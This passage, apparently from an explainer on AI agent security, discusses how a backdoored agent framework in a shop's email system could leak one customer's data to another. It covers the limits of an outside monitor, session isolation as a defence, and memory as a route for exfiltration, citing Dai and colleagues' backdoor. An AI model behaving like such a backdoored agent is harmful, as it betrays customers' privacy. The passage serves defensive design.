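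A broker outside the framework can monitor which records go in and which messages come out, but not how the framework combines the data. It therefore has to treat every message as if it might contain anything the framework has read. The safest response is to give the framework less to read. The shop could start a fresh copy of the agent for each customer's email, let it look up only that customer's orders, and allow it to reply only to that customer's address. A backdoor would then have no other customer's data to put in the reply.

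This would leave the shop's agent unable to remember earlier conversations. If the framework could save notes between sessions, it could store Anna's order and put it in its next reply to an attacker posing as a customer. Dai and colleagues' backdoor similarly used memory to carry stolen files from one session to another.
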